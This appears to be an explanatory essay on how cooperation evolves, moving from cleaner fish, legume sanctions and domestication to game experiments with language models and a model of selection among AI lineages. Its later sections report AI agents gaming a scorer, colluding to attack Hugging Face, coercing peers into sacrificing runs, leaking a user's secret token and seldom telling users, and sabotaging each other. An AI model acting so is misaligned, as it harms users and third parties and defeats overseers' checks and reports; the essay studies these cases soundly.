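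The result held for two species of cleaner. One of them roams over a large area, so its clients can't easily avoid it in future. This suggests that a client's freedom to leave during a visit can restrain even a cleaner with little future business to lose.

Hunger also affects whether cleaner fish cooperate. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, well-fed cleaners cooperated more than hungry ones, even though they depended less on their clients. But well-fed cleaners also cheated when the temptation was strong enough.

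### Sanctions

A legume can't reliably keep poor nitrogen fixers out of its roots, but it may still be able to treat them differently once they are inside. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes partner selection, which happens before a nodule forms, from *sanctions*, which happen afterwards.

In 2003, Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans impose sanctions. They used a single helpful strain of bacteria so that differences between strains could not explain the result. They replaced the air around some of the bacteria with argon and oxygen, leaving only a trace of nitrogen gas, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 per cent of normal.

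They did this to whole plants, to one half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. In the last two versions, the bacteria in argon and those in air lived on the same plant, so the plant's general health could not explain a difference between them. The bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen multiplied less at all three scales, and their reproductive success fell by about 50 per cent overall.

These bacteria were probably not short of nitrogen themselves. Kiers and her colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have been enough for them to quadruple in number during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment. They also found that the nodules in argon let in less oxygen within 48 hours, which suggests that the plant was restricting the supply.

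A penalty of this size could easily remove the advantage of cheating. In the example of the ten strains, one that stops fixing nitrogen gets 2.7 while the other nine each get 1.7. If the plant halves the cheat's share, it gets 1.35, which is less than the others get.

However, the bacteria in argon were not quite like natural cheats. Their nitrogen-fixing enzyme probably kept using energy to make hydrogen, so they may not have saved much energy by not fixing nitrogen. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) also used mutant bacteria with a defective form of this enzyme. They found that the host, a relative of alfalfa, suppressed symbiotic functions and activated its defences.

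Sanctions can also be graded. Kiers (2006) reports an experiment with nitrogen fixation set at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 per cent of its potential. The more nitrogen the bacteria fixed, the more successful they were. The plants imposed more severe sanctions when they received nitrate, which gave them another source of nitrogen.

Sanctions affect most rhizobia, at least on farms. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules, where plants can sanction them. Even so, poor fixers persist. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* shows that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, and *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* shows that wild lupine nodules often contain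 more than one strain. A poor fixer that shares a nodule with a good one can therefore escape part of the penalty.

A soybean's sanction isn't a designed incentive, because nobody added it to make bacteria cooperate. Natural selection could have favoured plants that spent less on useless nodules simply because they had more left for useful ones and for their own growth.

### How mutualisms end

In 2006, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can break down. One species may abandon the other, one may become a parasite, or the partners may go extinct.

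Seed plants have independently abandoned their original root fungi about 25 times, according to *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*. The break was stable only where the plants had other partners in their roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as catching insects. These plants could do without the original fungi, whether or not the fungi had cheated.

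Cooperation can also break down in only part of a population. *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (Yoder, 2020) discusses a wild legume whose bacteria have stopped cooperating on several separate occasions, though a large majority of the bacteria living with it still cooperate. Extinction is harder to observe after the fact, but Grasso and colleagues saw it in their simulations, where some populations evolved trading strategies that left no individual able to grow.

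Some biologists think that theory has exaggerated the danger from cheats. In 2017, Megan Frederickson argued that mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as cheating. MSUToday's *It's not cheating unless a species gets hurt* reports a strict definition from a group of biologists that included Frederickson. A cheat must do better than the average for its own population and leave its partner worse off than the average for the partner's population. The group reviewed several of the best-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners, but very little evidence that any were cheats in this sense. The soybean bacteria that fixed no nitrogen would not count as cheats, because they did worse than the bacteria that helped.

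But the lack of successful cheats could mean either that cheating was seldom worthwhile in the first place or that choice and sanctions made it unprofitable. In the second case, cheats could spread if choice or sanctions stopped working. Surveys of living species also leave out mutualisms that collapsed early and left no trace. The evidence therefore supports Frederickson's view that established mutualisms are durable, but it does not show that new ones would be.

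*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) discusses how rapid environmental change could turn partners into antagonists, or lead them to switch to new partners or abandon mutualism.

### The Red King effect

A mutualism can last even when one species takes most of the gain. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that the species that evolves more slowly can get the larger share. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, biologists' term for the advantage that faster evolution usually gives in a contest between predator and prey.

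Their game, as Veller and colleagues set it out, has two roles for each species, which we can call holding out for the larger share and giving way. In one version, the payoffs are these:

| | Species 2 gives way | Species 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 holds out** | 2 for species 1, 1 for species 2 | 0 for both |
| **Species 1 gives way** | 1.5 for both | 1 for species 1, 2 for species 2 |

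A member of one species does better by holding out only if fewer than a third of the other species also hold out. Suppose half of each species holds out at first. Giving way is then better in both species, so holding out becomes rarer in both. It falls below one third sooner in the faster-evolving species. From then on, members of the slower species do better by holding out, while members of the faster species still do better by giving way. The slower species ends up with 2 and the faster one with 1, because the faster one adapts first.

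This result depends on the payoffs. If each species gets only 0.5 when both give way, holding out is the better choice as long as fewer than 60 per cent of the other species hold out. From the same starting point, holding out now spreads in both species. The faster-evolving species passes 60 per cent first, so giving way becomes the better choice for the slower one, and the faster species gets the larger share.

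Veller and colleagues added chance and rare mutations to the model and found that, over a long enough period, differences in generation time and mutation rate had almost no effect on which species did better. Differences in population size and strength of selection still mattered, but their long-run effect was often the opposite of their short-run effect. In large populations under strong selection, the long-run outcome may take too long to matter in practice. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also reverse which species benefits. Slow evolution is therefore an advantage only under particular conditions.

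Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on plant partners with those of four related species that do not. The dependent ants had evolved faster. This suggests that mutualism doesn't generally slow evolution, but it doesn't show how the ants and plants divide the benefits of their partnership.

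### Domestication

A soybean can reduce how much its bacteria multiply, but some of the bacteria also live in the soil, where the plant has less influence. In *domestication*, one species controls the other's reproduction. A farmer who chooses which seeds to sow decides which plants have descendants, and can favour traits that would be useless or harmful in the wild. Maize, for example, holds its seeds so tightly on the cob that it can hardly spread them without people.

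Some ants have domesticated fungi without foresight. They grow the fungi for food and can't survive without them. In many of these species, a young queen takes a piece of the fungus with her when she leaves to found a new colony, so the fungus spreads when the ants do. A parasitic mould that infects the gardens harms both partners. In *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships*, Little and Currie (2009) propose that such parasites can help hold a partnership together.

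Biologists measure benefit by the number of descendants, and by that measure domesticated species have done very well. Chickens vastly outnumber the wild junglefowl they descend from. But this measure doesn't reflect how chickens live, or that people usually decide when they die.

Even a species that controls another's reproduction can select only for traits it can detect. Rice farmers have long pulled up barnyard grass, a weed that competes with their crop. They tended to miss the plants that looked most like rice, and some barnyard grass has evolved seedlings that are hard to tell from rice.

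## Do AI systems cooperate when nothing rewards them for it?

Researchers usually test for unrewarded cooperation by describing a game to a language model, asking for its move and counting its points. Scoring well doesn't change the model's parameters or cause more copies of it to be made. If the model plays for points, it does so because it was instructed to or because its training made this likely. These experiments can reveal whether a model is disposed to cooperate, but they can't show whether that disposition would last under selection unless the researchers simulate selection too.

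### What current models do

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games with one another and told each to maximise its own points. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Another was a *public goods game*, in which three players each kept a unit or put it into a pool. Each unit in the pool gave every player half a unit, so a contributor lost half a unit and the group gained half. In a *trust game*, one player chose whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the fourth game, two players each named a price, and the one who named the lower price gained at the other's expense.

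The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time when they played each game only once. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it kept its unit in about 80 per cent of public goods games. On a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 100, the six models averaged 7.

This average rose to 59 when the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. When players instead changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record, the average was 32, and it fell to 23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under these reputation rules, the models cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity would require.

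Changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference when partners stayed together. The models may still have taken the future into account. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a reciprocator is in a player's interest whenever the continuation probability is at least one half, and every value the researchers tried was above that.

The models were also told to maximise points, so a model that defected was following instructions. Almost none of the models' written reasoning in the one-off games mentioned trust or the common good. The experiment shows that any disposition these models have to help is too weak to override an instruction to look after themselves. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat someone if they had no such instruction.

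Some small models cooperate much more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five small open models that played 100 rounds. When partners changed between rounds, several models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people. But players gain little from reciprocity when they keep meeting strangers, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether a model was generous or had misunderstood the game.

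Size and age don't explain the differences between models very well. In *M-CARE* (2026), two copies of Mistral 7B cooperated with each other in every round of ten matches, while two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, both cooperated in only 52.8 per cent of rounds. In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested older models and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, whereas Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

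### Wording and known endings

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels but kept the payoffs the same, the steady cooperation disappeared. In 48 further games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model cooperated consistently in any of the dilemmas.

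The researchers also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected. They estimated how likely it was to cooperate after each of its 32 layers. Defection was the more likely move for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95 per cent, before falling to 39 per cent in the last layer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, it fell less at the end, to 82 per cent. The larger models therefore seem to have cooperated in this test largely because of an association with the word "Cooperate". An AI that does real work for people seldom has an option with that label.

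However, some behaviour in these games depends less on wording. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The researchers told the models that each game would last ten rounds. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 behaved the same way when the researchers changed the order of the options, used different letters for them and added cover stories.

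GPT-4 did go back to cooperating after the partner's defection when the researchers mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know this. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. This maximised its points, because GPT-4's choices would not affect the partner's.

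A game with ten announced rounds is a poor test of lasting cooperation, because a known ending favours defection from the start. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an ending more directly by giving models the same record of past play and changing only whether the instructions described a final round or possible further rounds. The models' choices depended on which instructions they were given.

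### The partner's identity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. With it, six of the nine never cooperated at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, switching at similarity scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at higher scores.

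The models' reasoning was mostly selfish. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With a score of 80 per cent, a benefit (*b*) of 3 and a cost (*c*) of 1, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, while defecting is worth 0 because the partner then defects either way. On this reasoning, cooperating is the better choice whenever similarity is greater than *c*/*b*, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

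This reasoning is disputed because a player's choice doesn't cause a similar partner to choose the same way. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker, which is why it defected even when the similarity score was 100 per cent. The effect also didn't require real similarity. Claude and Gemini responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

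An AI's choices are more likely to match its copies' choices than a person's, so this kind of reasoning gives it more reason to cooperate with its copies than with people.

### Where the disposition comes from

A language model may have learned to cooperate from human writing, which contains many examples of cooperation. Fine-tuning may have made it cooperative by rewarding helpful answers. Or the model may have worked out from the payoffs that cooperating is worthwhile. These explanations are hard to separate in a finished model, which has been through all the stages of training and can also reason.

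Liu and colleagues separated them in part by comparing models from before and after fine-tuning. They tested three versions from each of seven families of small models, with about 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version had only learned to predict text, the second had also trained on example answers, and the third had received further training based on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version then played one another for 200 rounds and were told that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another.

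In a prisoner's dilemma for three players, in which they could see up to 40 past rounds, the average results were these:

| Total benefit to the other two players, divided by the helper's cost | Base version | After training on example answers | After training on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| 2.0 | 52.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 1.4 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
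| 1.1 | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

On average, the fine-tuned versions also cooperated less than the base versions in the other five games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option. This is evidence that cooperation in games doesn't come from fine-tuning for helpfulness, at least in small models.

The base versions cooperated in about 54 per cent of rounds whether helping was worth a lot or hardly anything, which is close to the rate expected from picking between two labels at random. But in another game, where players gained by joining a shared project if enough others joined, they cooperated about 87 per cent of the time. Fine-tuned versions responded more to costs and benefits in most of the games, so some of their defection may have come from a better grasp of the payoffs. These results therefore don't justify concluding that human text makes models kind and fine-tuning makes them selfish.

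A longer record of past play also made the fine-tuned versions less cooperative. When Liu and colleagues let players see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points in versions trained on example answers and by about 11 in versions that had the further training. Base versions fell by only about 1 point on average, and in five of the seven families they cooperated more. The fine-tuned versions possibly cooperated less because old defections stay in view for longer, so a model that is slow to forgive has more of them to retaliate against. If so, an AI assistant that keeps a long record of its user's broken promises could become less cooperative with that user.

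Reasoning about payoffs can weaken cooperation too. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked their three larger models to reason step by step before each move, the 70-billion-parameter Llama went from cooperating in every round to almost never cooperating. The other two models' cooperation rates fell to averages of roughly 15 and 22 per cent, although one of them varied widely between runs. But reasoning doesn't always lead to defection. In CoopEval's repeated games, the models most often cited self-interest and strategy to justify their moves, and they cooperated far more than in the one-off games.

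A one-off game tests whether a model will give something up when it can expect nothing in return, which is cooperation without designed incentives in the strictest sense. But the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves over time. The same models averaged 7 on CoopEval's scale when they met once and 59 when they met repeatedly. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between the two fine-tuned versions also changed from one-off to repeated play, so a developer who tested only single decisions could misjudge the effect of the last stage of training.

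### Populations of models

Models with a cooperative disposition may still become less common if people copy whichever models score best. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this with a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units and could give some to a partner, who received double that amount. If two agents gave each other 5 units, both gained 5. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. After each game, the best-scoring half of the agents survived, and later generations received strategies from earlier ones.

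The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds* reports that cooperation depended on the model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently developed stable cooperation and gained the most. GPT-4o populations cooperated less over the generations, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations hardly cooperated. The researchers then introduced a way to create designed incentives by letting agents penalise each other. Claude's populations did even better, but cooperation among the Gemini agents declined.

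All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether Claude agents would have kept cooperating if some GPT-4o agents had joined them. In a mixed population, an agent that gives generously may be supporting rivals that will replace it.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier study by Willis and colleagues, in which strategies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed in simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperative agents had an advantage over aggressive ones, but Claude's results were sensitive to noise (moves that accidentally came out wrong). One hypothesis in the newer study is that better reasoning will make aggressive strategies more effective and shrink this advantage.

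Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among six models, starting with equal shares of each and running 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics. In the one-off games, GPT-4o and other more cooperative models died out, and the average score fell from 7 to 2. In the repeated games, the average score rose from 59 to 99.

Selection reduced cooperation where defection was rewarded and increased it where reciprocity was rewarded, as the theory predicts. The simulation changed only the models' shares of the population and introduced no new models, so it doesn't show that the cooperative population could resist a new model better at exploiting it.

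### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. Many were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and some of these agents started looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

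These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that the group reached some goals that a single agent probably could not have, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to get this information.

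Some of these agents needed persuading, while others sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, tried to delay, and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

This was cooperation, but the agents often gave up little. An agent with an impossible task and little time left had almost no chance of passing. Some also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would disqualify them for having seen an illegitimate solution, and one recruiter used this as an argument. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and the information from its sacrifice would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each, it gives up an average of 0.02 passes and the others gain an average of one in total.

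Most of the agents also ran on the same model, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favour help between such copies if that help led people to use or build on their model more. But the agents had been running for only a few days, so selection during the incident can't explain why they helped. The explanation must lie in their training, their instructions or the situation.

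In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses for the agents' behaviour. Training may have made them so agreeable that they gave in to pressure from others. They may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing. Or developers may have trained them in groups and rewarded them for shared results, in which case a designed incentive would have produced the behaviour. Rubin stresses that none of these hypotheses is proven, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

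The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved, although Greenblatt estimates it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They also studied only agents that had found the message board, so we can't infer from their results how often AI agents in general would make such sacrifices.

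### Cooperation at people's expense

When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the research to be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused after deciding the activity was malicious, according to the LessWrong version of the investigation.

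Cooperation among AI systems is not evidence that they will cooperate with humans. Suppose one agent gives up 1 unit to give another 3, and a person loses 5 as a result. The first agent has cooperated with the second, but the three parties together are worse off by 3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Artificial Altruism* makes the same distinction in its subtitle, "Why Rogue AIs Helped Each Other, Not Humans". This can also happen in ordinary business. If two companies' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, they help each other while customers pay more.

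In an experiment at the company AE Studio, AI agents could get help from other agents by betraying their user. Each coding agent had to repair a faulty pricing service and keep a secret access token safe. It could visit a forum where other agents had the solution, but had to hand over the token and run an untrusted script to get it. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that agents gave away the token in 15 per cent of 181 trials with this kind of forum, compared with 2 per cent of trials with ordinary forums. Only 8 of the 43 agents that handed it over told their users without prompting.

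This exchange benefited both AI parties and left the user worse off. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, refused every such request in 50 trials, so the outcome was not inevitable.

AI agents don't always side with each other. In August 2026, Inc. Russia reported on an Anthropic study in which agents with conflicting instructions treated one another as obstacles and sabotaged each other's work. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly settled these conflicts by force, while those running the more capable Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of cases. In some episodes, three agents agreed to hold a tournament and give way if they lost, even if this meant departing from their user's request.

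## Could competition among AI systems favour those that help humans?

### The pessimistic argument

Hendrycks argues, using examples like the following, that competition will favour AI systems that promote their own spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents usually behave alike, but occasionally the competitor's agent can make money from an illegal act that nobody will notice. Over the years it earns more, so other companies copy it.

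He starts from two premises. One is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and governments that put safety ahead of performance fall behind those that don't. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often in ways that harm others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. If one AI is easy to switch off, and another is so tied into a firm's daily work that switching it off would be expensive, the firm is more likely to keep the second one running.

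Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity will prevent this for long. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship, and AI systems far more capable than people might likewise gain little from working with us. He may be right, but it is still unclear what selection favours while AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

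In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the evolution of AI looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. People with foresight choose which systems to copy and can choose docile ones, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks would have a point if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human help. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, not domineering. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a continuing exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with three researchers who reject the domestication argument.

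A sycophantic system pleases its users without necessarily helping them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Harris similarly concludes from a mathematical argument that if genuine usefulness and deception both add to an AI's fitness, both will evolve.

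Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree partly about how well people can direct their support. Competition could favour helping if support goes mostly to systems that really help, but not if it goes to anything that looks helpful or to every system alike.

### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao work out how accurate people's support would have to be. The individual in their model is an *AI instance*, a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In each cycle of training and deployment, a *self-directed* instance uses all its resources to make more instances, while an *aligned* instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health work or infrastructure maintenance.

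A lineage's *aligned share* is the probability that any one of its instances will take the aligned action. The lineage passes this probability on from one cycle to the next. In a large lineage with an aligned share of 20 per cent, about a fifth of the instances help humans in each cycle.

Most cycles are normal, but in some a *shock* hits every instance at once. The cause might be a fault in shared parameters, a loss of power or hardware, or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances have successors only if humans restore them or the lineage can restore itself. The outcome depends on these quantities:

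- *p* is the probability that a cycle brings a shock.
- *c* is the cost of helping. Here it is a fraction of an instance's resources, unlike the fixed cost of 1 in the payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma.
- *m* is the number of successors that a self-directed instance has in a normal cycle if humans give it nothing extra.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. Humans support an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At one half, their support is indiscriminate. At 1, it goes only to instances that helped.
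- *r* is the difference between these two probabilities, 2*s* − 1.
- *B* is the reward that a supported instance receives in a normal cycle, as a fraction of *m*.
- *H* is human restoration capacity, the number of extra successors that a supported instance has after a shock.
- *A* is autonomous restoration capacity, the number of successors that every instance has after a shock without human help.

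An instance then has the following number of successors on average:

| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned instance** | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| **Self-directed instance** | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Subtracting one row from the other shows how helping affects an instance's number of successors. In a normal cycle, an aligned instance has *m*(*c* − *rB*) fewer successors than a self-directed one, but after a shock it has *rH* more.

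The table leaves out the general prosperity that aligned instances bring about because every lineage shares in it, just as all ten strains of bacteria share the food from their plant. An aligned instance can gain a competitive advantage only from the support that it receives and a self-directed one does not.

### Helping as insurance

Suppose that AI lineages can't restore themselves after a shock, and that humans restore only instances that helped and give no rewards in normal cycles. Each cycle has a 2 per cent chance of a shock, and helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources. A self-directed instance has 1.1 successors in a normal cycle, and each instance that humans restore has one successor after a shock.

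With these numbers, a shock happens once every 50 cycles on average. The last column below shows what happens to a lineage of 1,000 instances over 49 normal cycles and one shock.

| Aligned share | Average successors per instance in one cycle | Size after 49 normal cycles and one shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.078 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.069 | 6,520 |
| 20% | 1.060 | 7,930 |
| 50% | 1.034 | 4,320 |
| 100% | 0.990 | 610 |

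The lineage that never helps produces the most successors per cycle on average, yet it is the only one to die out. Averaged over all possible runs, it would grow from 1,000 instances to about 43,000 in 50 cycles. But a shock wipes it out in 64 per cent of runs, and the average comes entirely from the other 36 per cent, in which no shock happens and the lineage reaches 117,000.

A lineage's long-run size depends on the product of its growth in each cycle, so a single zero reduces it to zero. A lineage in which every instance helps avoids a zero but grows more slowly in every normal cycle. The lineage with an aligned share of 20 per cent loses only 2 per cent of its growth in a normal cycle, and a fifth of it survives the shock.

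Biologists call this kind of strategy *bet-hedging*. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) defines it as accepting a lower arithmetic mean number of offspring in exchange for a higher geometric mean, the average that determines compound growth. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020), the idea began as a way to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate. If some seeds stay dormant in the ground, the plant has fewer offspring in a good year, but a drought can't kill all its seeds.

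We can also calculate the best aligned share directly. Call it *f*. In this example, a shock multiplies the lineage by *f*, and a normal cycle multiplies it by 1.1(1 − *cf*). Over many cycles, a fraction *p* of them bring shocks, so the average logarithm of growth per cycle is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*) + a constant.

Increasing *f* raises the first term at the rate *p*/*f* and lowers the second at the rate (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*). These rates are equal when *f* = *p*/*c*, which is 0.20 for a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10.

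If a fifth of the instances each spend a tenth of their resources on humans, the lineage spends 2 per cent, which equals the probability of a shock. More generally, when humans give no rewards in normal cycles, selection in the model never favours a lineage that spends a larger fraction of its resources on helping than the probability of a shock. So if shocks are rare, humans get little help even under the best conditions.

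Helping can also spread from a single aligned lineage, whether it comes from training or from an unplanned change. Humans protect that lineage, so its advantage doesn't depend on how many other lineages help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, reciprocators need to meet enough other reciprocators to gain an advantage.

### How much help selection favours

Lo and Zhao's central result, Theorem 1, gives the aligned share with the highest long-run growth for any combination of these quantities, provided humans have some capacity to restore AI systems. There are three cases.

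If targeting accuracy is one half, the best share of aligned instances is zero, because aligned and self-directed instances get the same support and helping puts only the aligned ones at a disadvantage. Hendrycks's conclusion then follows no matter how much AI lineages depend on people.

If accuracy is above one half and *rB* ≥ *c*, the best aligned share is 100 per cent. An aligned instance then does at least as well as a self-directed one in a normal cycle, and better after a shock. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness, because accurate targeting directs the benefit back to the kind of instance that bore the cost. With a cost of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.95, the reward must be at least 11 per cent of an instance's normal yield. The arrangement is closer to ordinary trade than to insurance, since the reward covers the cost even if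 nothing fails.

The remaining case is the one in which helping costs more than humans pay for it in normal times. The best aligned share is then

*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) / (*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / *r* − (1 − *p*)(*A* / *H*) / *r*,

or zero if this is negative, or 100 per cent if it is above 1. Lo and Zhao name the three terms *hedge*, *leakage* and *substitution*.

The hedge term is the value of helping as insurance. It rises with the probability of a shock and falls with the net cost of helping. Without rewards, it equals *p*/*c*, the probability of a shock divided by the cost of helping. Leakage measures how much a lineage's reason to help weakens when humans restore some self-directed instances by mistake. Substitution measures how much that reason weakens when the lineage can restore itself and so needs human protection less.

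Return to the example in which a shock has a probability of 0.02, helping costs 0.10 and humans give no rewards.

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous capacity as a share of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.037 |

An error rate of 5 per cent therefore removes about a quarter of the help, and a modest ability to recover without humans removes most of the rest. In the last row, fewer than one instance in 25 helps humans, although humans still provide about 45 per cent of the lineage's recovery after a shock.

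The aligned share reaches zero well before targeting becomes random or AI becomes independent. In this example, selection favours giving no help unless targeting accuracy is above about 0.855, even for a lineage that can't restore itself. If autonomous capacity is at least about 20 per cent of human capacity, selection favours giving no help however accurate the targeting is. With an accuracy of 0.95, this limit is about 13 per cent. Whether AI systems will stay below such a limit depends on how their ability to maintain themselves develops.

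Rewards can make up for some of this. With an accuracy of 0.95 and no autonomous restoration, a reward worth 5 per cent of normal yield raises the best aligned share from about 15 to 31 per cent. The reward offsets less than half of what a system loses by helping, but the insurance then has to offset only the rest.

### Do copies of a model act independently?

A lineage can mix aligned and self-directed behaviour only if its instances don't all do the same thing at once. Lo and Zhao assume that each instance makes an independent random choice in every cycle. This may be a fair approximation for copies that different customers use for different tasks, but it is less plausible for thousands of agents working together on one project, or for copies that respond in the same way to the same news.

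In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out what happens if a lineage's instances always act as one. Selection then favours either helping in every cycle or never helping. In their example, after 49 normal cycles, a lineage that always helps ends up about 1/175 the size of one that never does. To offset this, an aligned instance must have about 175 times as many successors as a self-directed one when the shock comes.

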